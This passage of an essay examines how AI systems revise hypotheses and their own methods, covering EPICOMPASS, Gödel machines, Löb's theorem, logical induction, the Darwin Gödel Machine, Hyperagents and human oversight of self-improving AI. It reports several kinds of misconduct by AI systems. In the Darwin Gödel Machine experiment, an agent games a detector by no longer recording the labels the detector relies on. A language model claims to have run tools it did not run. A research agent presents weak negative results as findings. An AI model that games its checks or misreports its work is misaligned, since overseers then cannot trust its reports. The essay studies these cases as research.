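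Gelman and Shalizi don't recommend rejecting a model whenever it fails a test at a fixed significance level, because with enough data nearly every model will fail. They want to know how a model fails and whether the failure matters, so they prefer graphs to p-values. They think their approach is closer to Popper's than to induction. They note that physicists knew by about 1900 that Newton's physics had serious problems, before anyone had a replacement.

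But someone has to decide what to check. If the system in the urn example had counted only the white balls, it would have found ten, as the 50% model predicts. The philosopher Deborah Mayo says that a test is severe only if it would probably have found an error if there were one. Counting white balls is not a severe test of whether the order is random, but a system that had never considered the order would have no reason to look for a better test. Running many checks doesn't fully solve the problem either, since twenty independent checks of a true model at the 5% level have the same 64% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms do less harm if a failed check only leads to a closer look.

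*Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) notes that Gelman considers his own philosophy underdeveloped. This matters more for an AI system than for a statistician, because Gelman could look at a graph and think of a better model, but a program needs some way to choose the graphs and come up with the model.

Defenders of fixed standards could build a permanent set of checks into a system, giving it a fixed procedure for deciding when to look for new hypotheses. This would be an improvement, and it would work for the urn if the designers included a check on the order of draws. But the set of checks would also have gaps.

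### Leaving room for unknown theories

A Bayesian could try to allow for missing hypotheses inside the calculation. In 1970, the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true.

Suppose the system reserves 10% for the catch-all and gives each of its urn models 30%. To apply Bayes' rule, it also needs the probability of the 20 draws if none of its models is true. A value of 10^−8 lowers the catch-all to 0.3%, 10^−6 raises it to 25%, and 10^−4 raises it to 97%. The system can get almost any answer, and nobody can calculate the right value, because a theory nobody has thought of makes no definite predictions. Gelman and Shalizi reject the catch-all for this sort of reason, and they regard it as a large change to the calculation.

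Another option is to leave the figure blank, as the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn suggested in 2016. The system would then compare its models only with one another, without assigning any of them an overall probability. This is more honest, but the system would still need model checks to decide when to look for a new theory, because the calculation couldn't tell it.

The reserve is more useful once someone thinks of a new theory. Suppose a person looks at the draws and suggests that the colours always alternate. This theory gives the 20 draws a probability of one half, since the first ball could have been either colour. Even if the system takes only 0.1% from the reserve as the theory's prior, the theory ends up ahead of the 50% model by more than 1,600 to 1. But somebody had to choose that 0.1% after seeing the draws, for a theory designed to fit them.

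### Old evidence

The philosopher Clark Glymour described a more general version of this difficulty in 1980, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence. His main example was the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right rate, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory.

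It is hard to see how Bayes' rule could agree with them. For a theory T and evidence E, the rule is:

P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E)

By 1915, physicists were already certain of the evidence from Mercury's orbit, so its probability, P(E), was 1, and so was its probability given general relativity, P(E | T). By Bayes' theorem, the evidence therefore doesn't change the theory's probability, and so appears to give it no support.

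One reply is to ask how probable the orbit would have seemed to someone who did not know about it. This gives a sensible answer in simple cases, but it is often unclear what else such a person would have believed. The philosopher Daniel Garber suggested instead that physicists learned something new in 1915, namely that Einstein's theory implies the observed orbit. This seems closer to what happened, but standard Bayesian reasoners already know everything that follows from their theories, so Garber's reply requires a different account of learning.

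Solomonoff induction avoids the problem because its prior already covers every computable theory and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Scientists can't measure the length of their theories nearly as precisely. In practice, they give more credit to a successful prediction than to an explanation of something already known, unless the theory left little room for adjustment. General relativity, for example, had no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to match Mercury's orbit.

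The theorem behind POPPER requires that nobody choose a test by looking at the data it will use, so the agent that designs the experiments sees the column names in each table but not the contents. Even this may not be enough if the language model has read papers about the same data. The rule is good protection against fitting a hypothesis to noise. But if scientists applied it to everything, Mercury's orbit would not have counted as evidence for general relativity in 1915, because astronomers had measured it decades earlier.

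### Systems that people have built

Systems that revise their hypotheses as they experiment have existed since at least the 2000s. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes Adam, a robot scientist that he and his colleagues built in that decade to study yeast genes. Adam expressed competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probabilities of the hypotheses. King considers it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through this whole cycle.

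Adam could revise its assessment of the hypotheses, but it expressed them in a logical language people had given it. Earlier programs such as AM and EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat began developing in the 1970s, explored ways for a machine to invent concepts its designers had not specified. King is very optimistic about AI scientists, but he says the problem of getting a machine to invent such concepts remains unresolved.

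*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces EPICOMPASS, a more recent system that tries to help language-model agents notice when their hypotheses are inadequate. The researchers built it after studying how a basic agent failed. In about a quarter of the failures they sorted, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

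EPICOMPASS keeps a tree of hypotheses and marks each experiment as supporting, conflicting with or irrelevant to each one. The language model then assigns beliefs to the hypotheses. When the agent needs a new hypothesis, it generates four and chooses one, considering how well each fits the evidence and whether it opens a new direction. The agent must review the whole tree before submitting an answer.

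The beliefs must add up to 1, so by themselves they have the same weakness as the three urn models. If every hypothesis is bad, the least bad one can still get most of the belief. The marks for conflicting evidence partly make up for this, because they work like model checks and don't depend on a rival hypothesis. EPICOMPASS keeps a list of unexplained observations and possible directions instead of reserving probability for unknown theories, so it doesn't have to invent a number for them. It also tests each new hypothesis against all the earlier experiments, so it counts old evidence as fully as new evidence.

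Yu and colleagues tested EPICOMPASS in simulated worlds. In NewtonBench, an agent has to discover physical laws that the designers have altered. For example, it might choose two masses and the distance between them, measure the force, and work out how gravity behaves in that world. In ActiveSciBench-Chem, the agent has to find the law for the speed of a chemical reaction. They compared EPICOMPASS with the basic agent and with a version of POPPER, which tried to refute the agent's hypothesis before the agent submitted an answer. The table shows how often each found the right law.

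| Task and language model | Basic agent | With POPPER-style tests | EPICOMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewtonBench, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 53.7% | 60.9% |
| NewtonBench, Gemini-3.7-Flash | 37.7% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| NewtonBench, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| Chemistry, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 64.2% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| Chemistry, Gemini-3.7-Flash | 87.7% | 70.4% | 90.1% |
| Chemistry, Muse-Glimmer-30B | 69.1% | 67.9% | 85.2% |

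The attempts at refutation helped in three of the six comparisons, made no difference in one and did harm in two, so a rule that catches wrong answers does not always lead to more correct ones. The largest effect was a fall of 17 points. Every method had the same experimental budget, so the tests may have used up experiments that the agent needed for exploring.

EPICOMPASS did best in all six, but the gains came more from correcting beliefs than from finding new ideas. In 243 attempts at NewtonBench, the share in which the agent kept a hypothesis despite conflicting evidence fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. The share in which it explored too narrow a range of hypotheses fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%, or about five attempts.

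Better predictions didn't always bring better explanations either. A third benchmark, DiscoverPhysics, scores both the agent's predictions of how objects move in an invented world and its explanation of why they move that way. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, EPICOMPASS cut the prediction error to a tenth of the basic agent's, but its explanation score was slightly lower (0.506 compared with 0.539). With the other two language models, it did better than the basic agent on both. This mixed result gives some support to Deutsch's distinction between prediction and explanation, though the difference in explanation scores is small.

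### Proposals for changing the framework

Other researchers have described how a system might make larger changes, but have not yet built one that does. *Towards Strong AI* (Eschker and Liu, 2024) proposes a framework called "transformational beliefs", in which a system creates a model, explores its consequences and evaluates it against new data. If the model performs badly enough, the system creates a different one.

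In their illustration, a system has ten measurements that seem to come from a single group, then receives an eleventh. If the new measurement is close to the others, the system adjusts its estimate of the average. If it is too far away, the system concludes that there are two groups. With a 5% significance level and a correction for eleven measurements, "too far" would mean roughly 2.6 standard deviations from the average. A birdwatcher might similarly realise that an unusual bird belongs to a species not on the list.

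Here a fixed test triggers a change of model, but the new model was always available because Eschker and Liu had already decided that the measurements come from some number of groups. The system only has to change that number. It could not conclude, for instance, that the measurements drift over time or that the instrument is faulty. Eschker and Liu do not claim to have solved this problem, and they accept that their framework rests mainly on inductive reasoning.

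Their main historical example shows how hard the general problem is. In the 1820s, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. The theory might have been wrong at great distances, the observations might have been inaccurate, or an unknown planet might have been pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams assumed there was a planet and calculated its position, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier later tried the same explanation for a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but there was no planet, and the theory had to change. In both cases a test could show that prediction and observation disagreed, but not whether to add a planet or replace Newton's theory.

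*Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) proposes systems that combine simulations, experiments and a memory that separates hypotheses from established claims. Duraisamy thinks these systems will always need human judgment, partly because scientific revolutions change the criteria for judging theories as well as the theories themselves.

Part of his argument relies on Gödel's proof that formal systems are incomplete and on Roger Penrose's claim that human insight goes beyond any algorithm. That part is weak because nobody has shown that people escape the limits that apply to programs. His point about changing criteria is better, but it supports keeping people involved only while they judge new criteria better than machines do, and researchers can test whether they do.

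### New mathematics under a fixed rule

The best evidence that a fixed standard can be compatible with discovery comes from mathematics. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules, and nothing an AI system learns while looking for a proof can change those rules.

Programs have found new mathematics under fixed rules. In 1996, EQP, a theorem prover written by William McCune, proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a more recent example, AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Its developers report improvements on mathematical tasks. A proof that nobody has formalised may still contain errors, so mathematicians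 still need to check it.

The proof checker Lean places no restrictions on how someone finds a proof. A system can guess, use analogies or make thousands of failed attempts, and Lean will reject the mistakes. The standard for accepting an answer can therefore be fixed while the method of looking for one stays open.

Still, a proof checker doesn't determine whether a theorem is interesting or whether the formal definitions capture what mathematicians meant, and it can't settle a question that its axioms leave open. Few scientific questions have a checker like Lean. A false theory can predict an experiment's result exactly, and a researcher can run a valid test of a question that doesn't matter.

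### Open-ended research

AI agents have also beaten human experts at some research tasks with automatic scoring, such as improving the training of small language models. Kirgis and colleagues tested how an agent performs without a score to improve. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, then asked the papers' authors to review the results as if for a leading conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and additional computing power for experiments.

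The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented the negative results as findings, even though the tests had little power to detect an effect. In both runs, the agent gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. It also left more than half of the money for the language model unspent.

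Kirgis and colleagues told the agent to get reviews from other AI systems. Over dozens of rounds, its review process never recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the same problems that the human authors later found. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviews were repeatedly right, as a good model check would be, but the agent did not come up with a better study. Yu and colleagues found a milder version of this weakness in EPICOMPASS, which made agents more willing to drop a refuted hypothesis but only slightly better at finding unfamiliar ones.

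Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues accepted these drawbacks because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When two committees at a major AI conference reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

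### Testing whether a system can leave its framework

Neither of these studies directly tests whether a system can abandon the framework it started with. NewtonBench comes closest, because its altered laws contradict the physics that language models learn in training. On the hardest laws, EPICOMPASS found the right answer in 51% to 71% of attempts when the law appeared alone, but in only 11% to 18% when it was part of a complex system. Evidently, agents can sometimes give up a textbook formula. But the benchmark specifies which quantities they can vary and measure, so an agent only has to find a new relation between them, whereas Einstein had to change what physicists meant by time and space.

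A more demanding test would be to train a language model only on texts written before a scientific revolution. For example, researchers could train a model on texts from before 1900, describe the problem with Mercury's orbit to it, and see whether it proposed anything like general relativity. If it did, this would be strong evidence that training on one framework does not confine a system to it.

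Researchers would learn less from a failure. There is far less text from before 1900 than from today, so the model would be weaker in general and might fail for that reason. The researchers would also have to remove modern introductions, later editions and misdated texts, any of which could reveal the answer. Even their question could give it away, because asking about Mercury singles out an anomaly that turned out to matter.

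Researchers could partly deal with the last problem by including anomalies that had ordinary explanations. They might train a second model on texts from before 1846 and give it the irregular orbit of Uranus. A system that proposed a new theory of gravity for both planets would have been right about Mercury but missed Neptune.

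## How a system can examine and change its own methods

A system that can find new hypotheses may also find new ways of judging them. It then has only its present methods for deciding whether a new way is better than the old one. Researchers have designed systems that make this decision by proof, by a kind of betting market, or by trial and error.

### Changing code only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the most cautious design, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how statements of arithmetic can refer to themselves.

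The machine starts with ordinary code for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the designer's assumptions about the environment, and a utility function, which measures how well the machine is doing. The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would yield more expected utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

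The machine compares making a rewrite now with keeping its code and continuing to search, so the comparison allows for better rewrites it might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available to it, given its utility function and assuming that its axioms are consistent. A proof that a rewrite helps also covers the effects on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need another program to evaluate its judgments.

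Some of these proofs could be easy. For example, the machine might show that doubling the speed of one part of its proof searcher would save far more time than the change would take, without working out the exact utility of either option.

Mistaken axioms are much harder to correct than slow code. Suppose one axiom is that balls come out of an urn in random order. The machine could then prove that code for tracking the order is a waste of time, and might delete it. A long run of strictly alternating colours would not change this, because a random process can produce any run of colours. The machine is allowed to edit its axioms, but it could never prove from them that they are false and should therefore be replaced. A designer could choose weaker axioms, for instance that the environment follows some computable pattern, but the machine could still never come to accept a possibility that those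 axioms rule out.

The machine also has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Gödel showed that every consistent system of axioms of this kind leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, because people cannot do much either if no proof exists. But people often try out a change and adopt it without a proof.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

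A machine that relies on proofs has a more specific problem when it considers a successor that also relies on proofs. The problem comes from a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it already proves P. This follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves the conditional, and add the denial of P to T as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove P. But T proves P exactly when adding the denial of P leads to a contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, which means that T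 proves P.

Suppose a machine that reasons with T is considering building a successor that also reasons with T. The successor will take an action only after proving that the action is safe. The machine can't foresee every proof the successor will find, so it tries to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this for a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would therefore have to prove each action safe before building the successor, which defeats the purpose of building one.

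Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI. It arises even if T has no faults and the successor is the same machine a day later. A rewrite that makes the code faster but leaves its conclusions the same may avoid the problem, since the machine can compare the two versions without checking whether their conclusions are true. The problem is serious when the successor will reach conclusions of its own.

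One way around this problem is for each machine to build a successor with weaker axioms. An axiom system T cannot prove that everything it proves is true, but a stronger system, consisting of T and that assumption, can. A designer could add 100 such assumptions. Each generation would have to give up one of them, so the axioms would weaken with every change, and after 100 generations the machine could approve no more successors of this kind.

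### Beliefs as market prices

People trust their own future reasoning without proof that it is sound, and they are usually right to. A system might do the same if it had degrees of confidence in mathematical claims, including claims about itself. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out a way to do this in *Logical Induction* (2016) and describe it again in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

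"Logical Induction" treats the system's probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means that the system gives the statement a probability of 30%. Every day, the system publishes new prices, while a separate program slowly proves theorems from a set of axioms. Traders, which are also programs, buy and sell shares based on these prices.

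The system is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the system keeps charging 30 cents for shares that pay $1 if a statement such as "the millionth digit of π is a 7" is true. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share for each of many digits will make an average of 20 cents per share, and the total profit will grow without limit. To prevent this, the system has to lower its prices until they are close to 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better.

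Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this condition. Roughly, the program keeps adding traders, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices at which the traders as a group gain almost nothing.

Such a system can learn from patterns long before it has proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved claims from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After confirming enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one, even if a proof would take years.

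A logical inductor also handles statements about itself, such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the statement is true, and traders profit by buying. If the price is 60 cents, the statement is false, and they profit by selling. With one such statement each day, the prices approach 50 cents. Traders cannot exploit tiny differences on either side, because the rules require their orders to change gradually with the price.

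Putnam's construction produces statements of this kind because each bit is the one to which the predictor assigned the lower probability. A logical inductor therefore fails to predict the sequence, but its probabilities approach one half, which is reasonable when each bit depends on the inductor's own probabilities.

### What the self-trust result shows

A radical probabilist requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities the reasoner expects to have later. Logical inductors satisfy a version of this requirement, but a reasoner can meet it without trusting its later self. Suppose a reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50% and expects to work out the answer tomorrow but then believe the opposite. Its expected probability for tomorrow is still 50%, so it meets the requirement even though it expects to be wrong.

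Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that, roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, then it gives the statement a probability of at least about 90% now. Löb's theorem prevents a proof-based machine from having a closely similar property. The logical inductor can have this one because it concerns high confidence, not certainty, and holds only approximately.

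Even this has an exception for statements such as "my later probability for this statement will be below 90%". If the reasoner supposes that the later probability will be above 90%, it can tell that the statement is false, so it should not defer to its later self. The theorem avoids this problem by giving the reasoner only a slightly blurred view of its later probabilities.

The result is of limited use to a designer. It concerns what happens in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues warn that they have only poor bounds on how long that is. Their program is also very inefficient, and it doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about. More importantly, the later self that the reasoner trusts is the same program with more time to think, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a system should trust a successor that works differently.

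A logical inductor's axioms, its condition on prices and its limit on how long traders may run all stay fixed. Each trader represents a method of reasoning, and the influence of different traders changes. A logical inductor is therefore a fixed rule under which methods compete, like Solomonoff's mixture, but unlike the mixture it is computable and can form beliefs about its own reliability.

### A reasoner inside the world it models

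Solomonoff induction leaves the reasoner out of the world it predicts. Its hypotheses are all programs, but the reasoner is uncomputable, so no hypothesis can contain it. AIXI, the theoretical agent built on the same prior, treats its actions as inputs to the world from outside. It can learn that a fire destroys computers, but it cannot represent the possibility that a fire would change how it reasons.

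AIXI is a poor basis for examining one's own methods, because an AIXI agent has no beliefs about its own methods. Two AIXI agents also have trouble predicting each other, because neither is in the other's hypothesis space.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. If one of these hypotheses is true, the agent's predictions approach the correct probabilities, even if other agents are learning too.

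It is hard to ensure that the list includes the true hypothesis, because that hypothesis has to describe agents that are considering the same list. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It can answer at random when a question would otherwise lead to a paradox. The oracle lets the agents consider every computable universe and also universes that contain agents like themselves.

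An agent that includes itself in its model can learn about others from its own behaviour. Suppose two copies of an AI system each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets $5. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world will refuse, because refusing pays $2 more if the other cooperates and $1 more if it doesn't. An agent that instead expects its copy to choose as it does will compare $3 with $1 and cooperate.

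When a copy of a system checks its conclusions, the system should give the copy's agreement less weight if the copy is likely to share its faults. A system could also notice regular errors in its past predictions, such as overconfidence, and expect similar errors in future ones.

But an agent can predict its own reasoning without judging whether that reasoning is good. Meulemans and colleagues' ideal agents keep Bayes' rule and a prior that favours simple universes, whatever they learn about themselves. They also choose actions by what those actions would be evidence for, as people do when they take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers dispute this standard for choosing actions, and the agents have no procedure for reconsidering it.

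### Replacing proof with tests

In practice, it is usually impossible to prove that a change to an AI system will help. Giving a coding agent another tool, for example, may improve it or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and some code that lets it run commands and edit files. The language model never changes. In each round, the system:

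1. picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have not yet produced many others;
2. has that agent study records of its own performance, propose an improvement and make the change in its own code;
3. tests the new agent on programming tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well;
4. adds the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best one.

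The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents. This was useful because the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two changes that lowered the score. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that line. The Gödel machine would also have rejected those changes unless it could first prove that they would lead to something better.

A system selected for its score on one test might have learned only how to do well on that test. To check, Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent the Polyglot tasks, which had played no part in its development, and it solved 28.9% of them. It also outperformed the original agent when they replaced the language model. The changes therefore helped with programming more generally, at least on tasks of this type.

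### A perfect score without a solution

Another experiment in the same paper had a less reassuring result. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it had not, and reported the supposed output. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce these false reports. They scored each agent with a detector that relied on special labels in the agent's records, and told the agents not to change the labels.

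One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real progress on the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two rounds of changes without solving it. That agent had stopped recording the labels the detector used to find the problem.

The standard for accepting changes stayed fixed throughout. The agent didn't edit the detector, and Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from it. This kind of gaming was more common when they left the code visible. So a designer who wants a fixed test has to protect both the test and the records it depends on. A system that could also rewrite its test would have an even easier way to improve its score.

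### Editing the procedure for making changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the instructions for finding improvements are fixed. Under them, the agent studies its programming failures and proposes one new feature, which is little help with other kinds of work. Getting better at another kind of work, such as writing poetry, also doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the code for doing a task and the code for making changes into a single program that can edit both. They initially told the system only to modify any part of the code. They then tested it on two tasks that involve more than programming. It had to predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected papers on AI, and write the reward that a simulated four-legged robot would learn from. The table shows the median test scores from five runs.

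| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Procedure for changes kept fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive of earlier agents | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The scores of zero for paper decisions are misleading, since the starting agent failed only because it did not give its answers in the required format. Part of the improvement came from fixing the format. The difference between the last two rows is small and could be due to chance. The experiment shows that the system can do about as well as one whose procedure people adapted to the task, but not that it does better.

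A further test gives stronger evidence that the procedure itself improved. Zhang and colleagues applied the procedures that had developed on these two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Starting from the same simple agent as before, these procedures produced agents that scored 0.620 within 50 rounds. In the median run, the original procedure produced no agent that scored above zero.

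The system had added ways to examine its own work, recording which changes had helped and storing explanations of why others had failed. In one case it detected that it was accepting 99% of papers and getting only 49% of the decisions right. After it corrected this, its accuracy rose to 63%.

The system's notes from another run show it revising its standard for judging papers. One version of the instructions was 63% accurate but too harsh. A later version accepted 94% of papers, and accuracy fell to 52%. The system attributed the leniency to phrases such as "critical yet fair". It then wrote explicit grounds for rejection and made rejection the default in borderline cases.

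### What still judges the changes

The system could do this because it could compare its decisions with those people had already made, but it could not check whether those people had been right. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system like this will learn whatever biases are in the decisions, and may make them worse. It can revise its standard for a good paper repeatedly, but only towards the standard implicit in the data.

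The tests, the data, the language model and the number of rounds all stayed fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing which agents to develop further was fixed as well. When Zhang and colleagues let the system edit that rule, its average score on the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for choosing at random and 0.532 for the rule they had written themselves. These differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the system's rule was better than theirs.

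*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its descendants' success as well as its own. This gives some credit to changes that help only later, but someone still has to define success. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists both Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as systems that can edit their own procedures for making changes.

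None of this refutes the argument that revision always needs some rule for revising. Zhang and colleagues accept that every system they could build would have some fixed boundary, and see their work as moving it outward. They kept the tests outside this boundary partly to prevent gaming. They also found that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the tests and tasks never changed. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that the more freely a system can change itself, the harder it is to ensure that the changes remain improvements.

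### Errors that nobody can correct

A designer has to weigh the risk that fixed standards will leave the system stuck with a mistake against the risk that revisable standards will drift away from the truth.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the first risk in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people. Such a system might start with a prior that permanently rules out an uncomputable universe, as Solomonoff's does. Or its prior might rule out moral facts or a mind separate from the body.

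Bostrom worries that a system with a mistaken prior might still be extremely capable. Most practical tasks do not depend on whether the universe is computable, and animals get by with very crude pictures of the world. So a system could be wrong about computability, succeed at all of those tasks, and still act disastrously when the question mattered. Its designers could not take its success as evidence that its deeper assumptions were sound.

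He doubted that people would settle the foundations of epistemology before someone built such a system, so he suggested specifying its standards indirectly. He argued that they would not have to be perfect, because a system with sound fundamentals could recognise its remaining mistakes and gradually repair them. This is plausible, but designers still have to work out which fundamentals are enough, since even the counter-inductive reasoner examines its own record and tries to act on what it finds.

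### Leaving the question to capable systems

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more willing to leave such questions to the systems themselves. In posts from around the same time, he argued that designers do not need to solve the problem of stable self-improvement before building AI with human-level abilities. In his view, whether to change itself is one more hard decision for a system to make. If it reasons about AI design as well as its designers do, it should be able to decide as well as they could and see the same reasons for caution.

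He also applied this to the obstacle from Löb's theorem. No agent can formally prove that everything it believes is true, but he expected a human-level reasoner to handle this correctly, as a case of making decisions while uncertain about mathematics. Logical induction somewhat supports this view, since it shows that a reasoner can have a useful kind of trust in itself without proving its own soundness.

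Christiano's argument is about ability, which may not be enough. The agent that stopped recording the labels had found an effective way to raise its score, and a more capable agent with the same objective might find one that was harder to notice. The argument works best for a system that is already trying to get the right answer and only lacks a good method. It is also less convincing for subjects such as philosophy, because a system might reason very well about AI design and still have no reliable way to tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones.

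Small chances of error also add up. Suppose each revision has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that the system can never detect. After 100 revisions, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. People or other systems checking from outside could find and correct many of these faults.

### Whether people are safe correctors

The obvious safeguard is to have people approve the changes, which requires enough people to review them all. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 agents in about two weeks, few enough that someone could read every change. Nobody could read thousands of changes a day, and Zhang and colleagues warn that systems like theirs may come to change faster than people can check them.

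In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post, Wei Dai makes the more basic objection that people are too flawed to be safe builders or overseers of powerful AI. He thinks they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad, and are easily misled by flattery and plausible arguments. Much of what they do, in his view, is about status, though they rarely admit it when they discuss how to make the future go well. He also argues that they don't understand philosophy well enough to know how to fix these problems.

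If Dai is right, making a system responsive to human correction is not enough to make it safe. He also doubts that giving people more time to think would be enough. Some writers hope for a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would secure itself against disaster and then work out what to do with the future. Dai thinks people would first have to correct their own faults, which could take a very long time and might not succeed.

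He is hopeful because people have somehow made progress on these problems over thousands of years, although nobody can fully explain how. He would therefore preserve the conditions in which this happened and prevent any person or AI system from gaining the power to end the process permanently.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written about the Long Reflection, replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He agreed that people should continue the messy process behind past moral progress. He thought the process could be improved, but he was wary of formalising it, because that might make it more likely to get stuck. He was also unsure what it means to say that people are bad at philosophy. The claim seems to need a standard of comparison, and there are no better philosophers to compare humanity with, as there are better players to compare a chess player with.

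Ord has written about making humanity safe first and reflecting afterwards. But Dai thinks humanity would not be safe until it had mostly finished correcting itself, because in the meantime people might make serious mistakes or stop correcting themselves too early out of overconfidence.

Another reader used an example from arithmetic to explain the value of outside correction. Suppose someone spends a hundred years trying to factorise a huge number and finds only 2 and 7. A stranger then suggests another factor, which the person could not have found alone but can check with a single division. If the stranger instead hypnotised the person into believing that the answer is 2 × 2, this would also be an outside influence that changed the person's mind, but it would not improve their answer.

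This suggests a partial answer to Dai. People can safely correct a system more capable than themselves, or accept its corrections, if they can check an answer more easily than they can find it. Formal proofs and many programs are easier to check than to find. This is much less clear for philosophy, where people may be no better at recognising a good argument than at producing one. It is also less clear for the choice of a prior, since different priors can make the same predictions for as long as anyone checks them.

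The same reader thought that past progress had depended on many people with different blind spots pointing out one another's mistakes. If a few AI systems did most of the world's thinking, that variety might disappear. A standard those systems shared would then be hard to correct, even if the people in charge were free to change it, because few of them would be able to notice the problem.

### What developers tell their models

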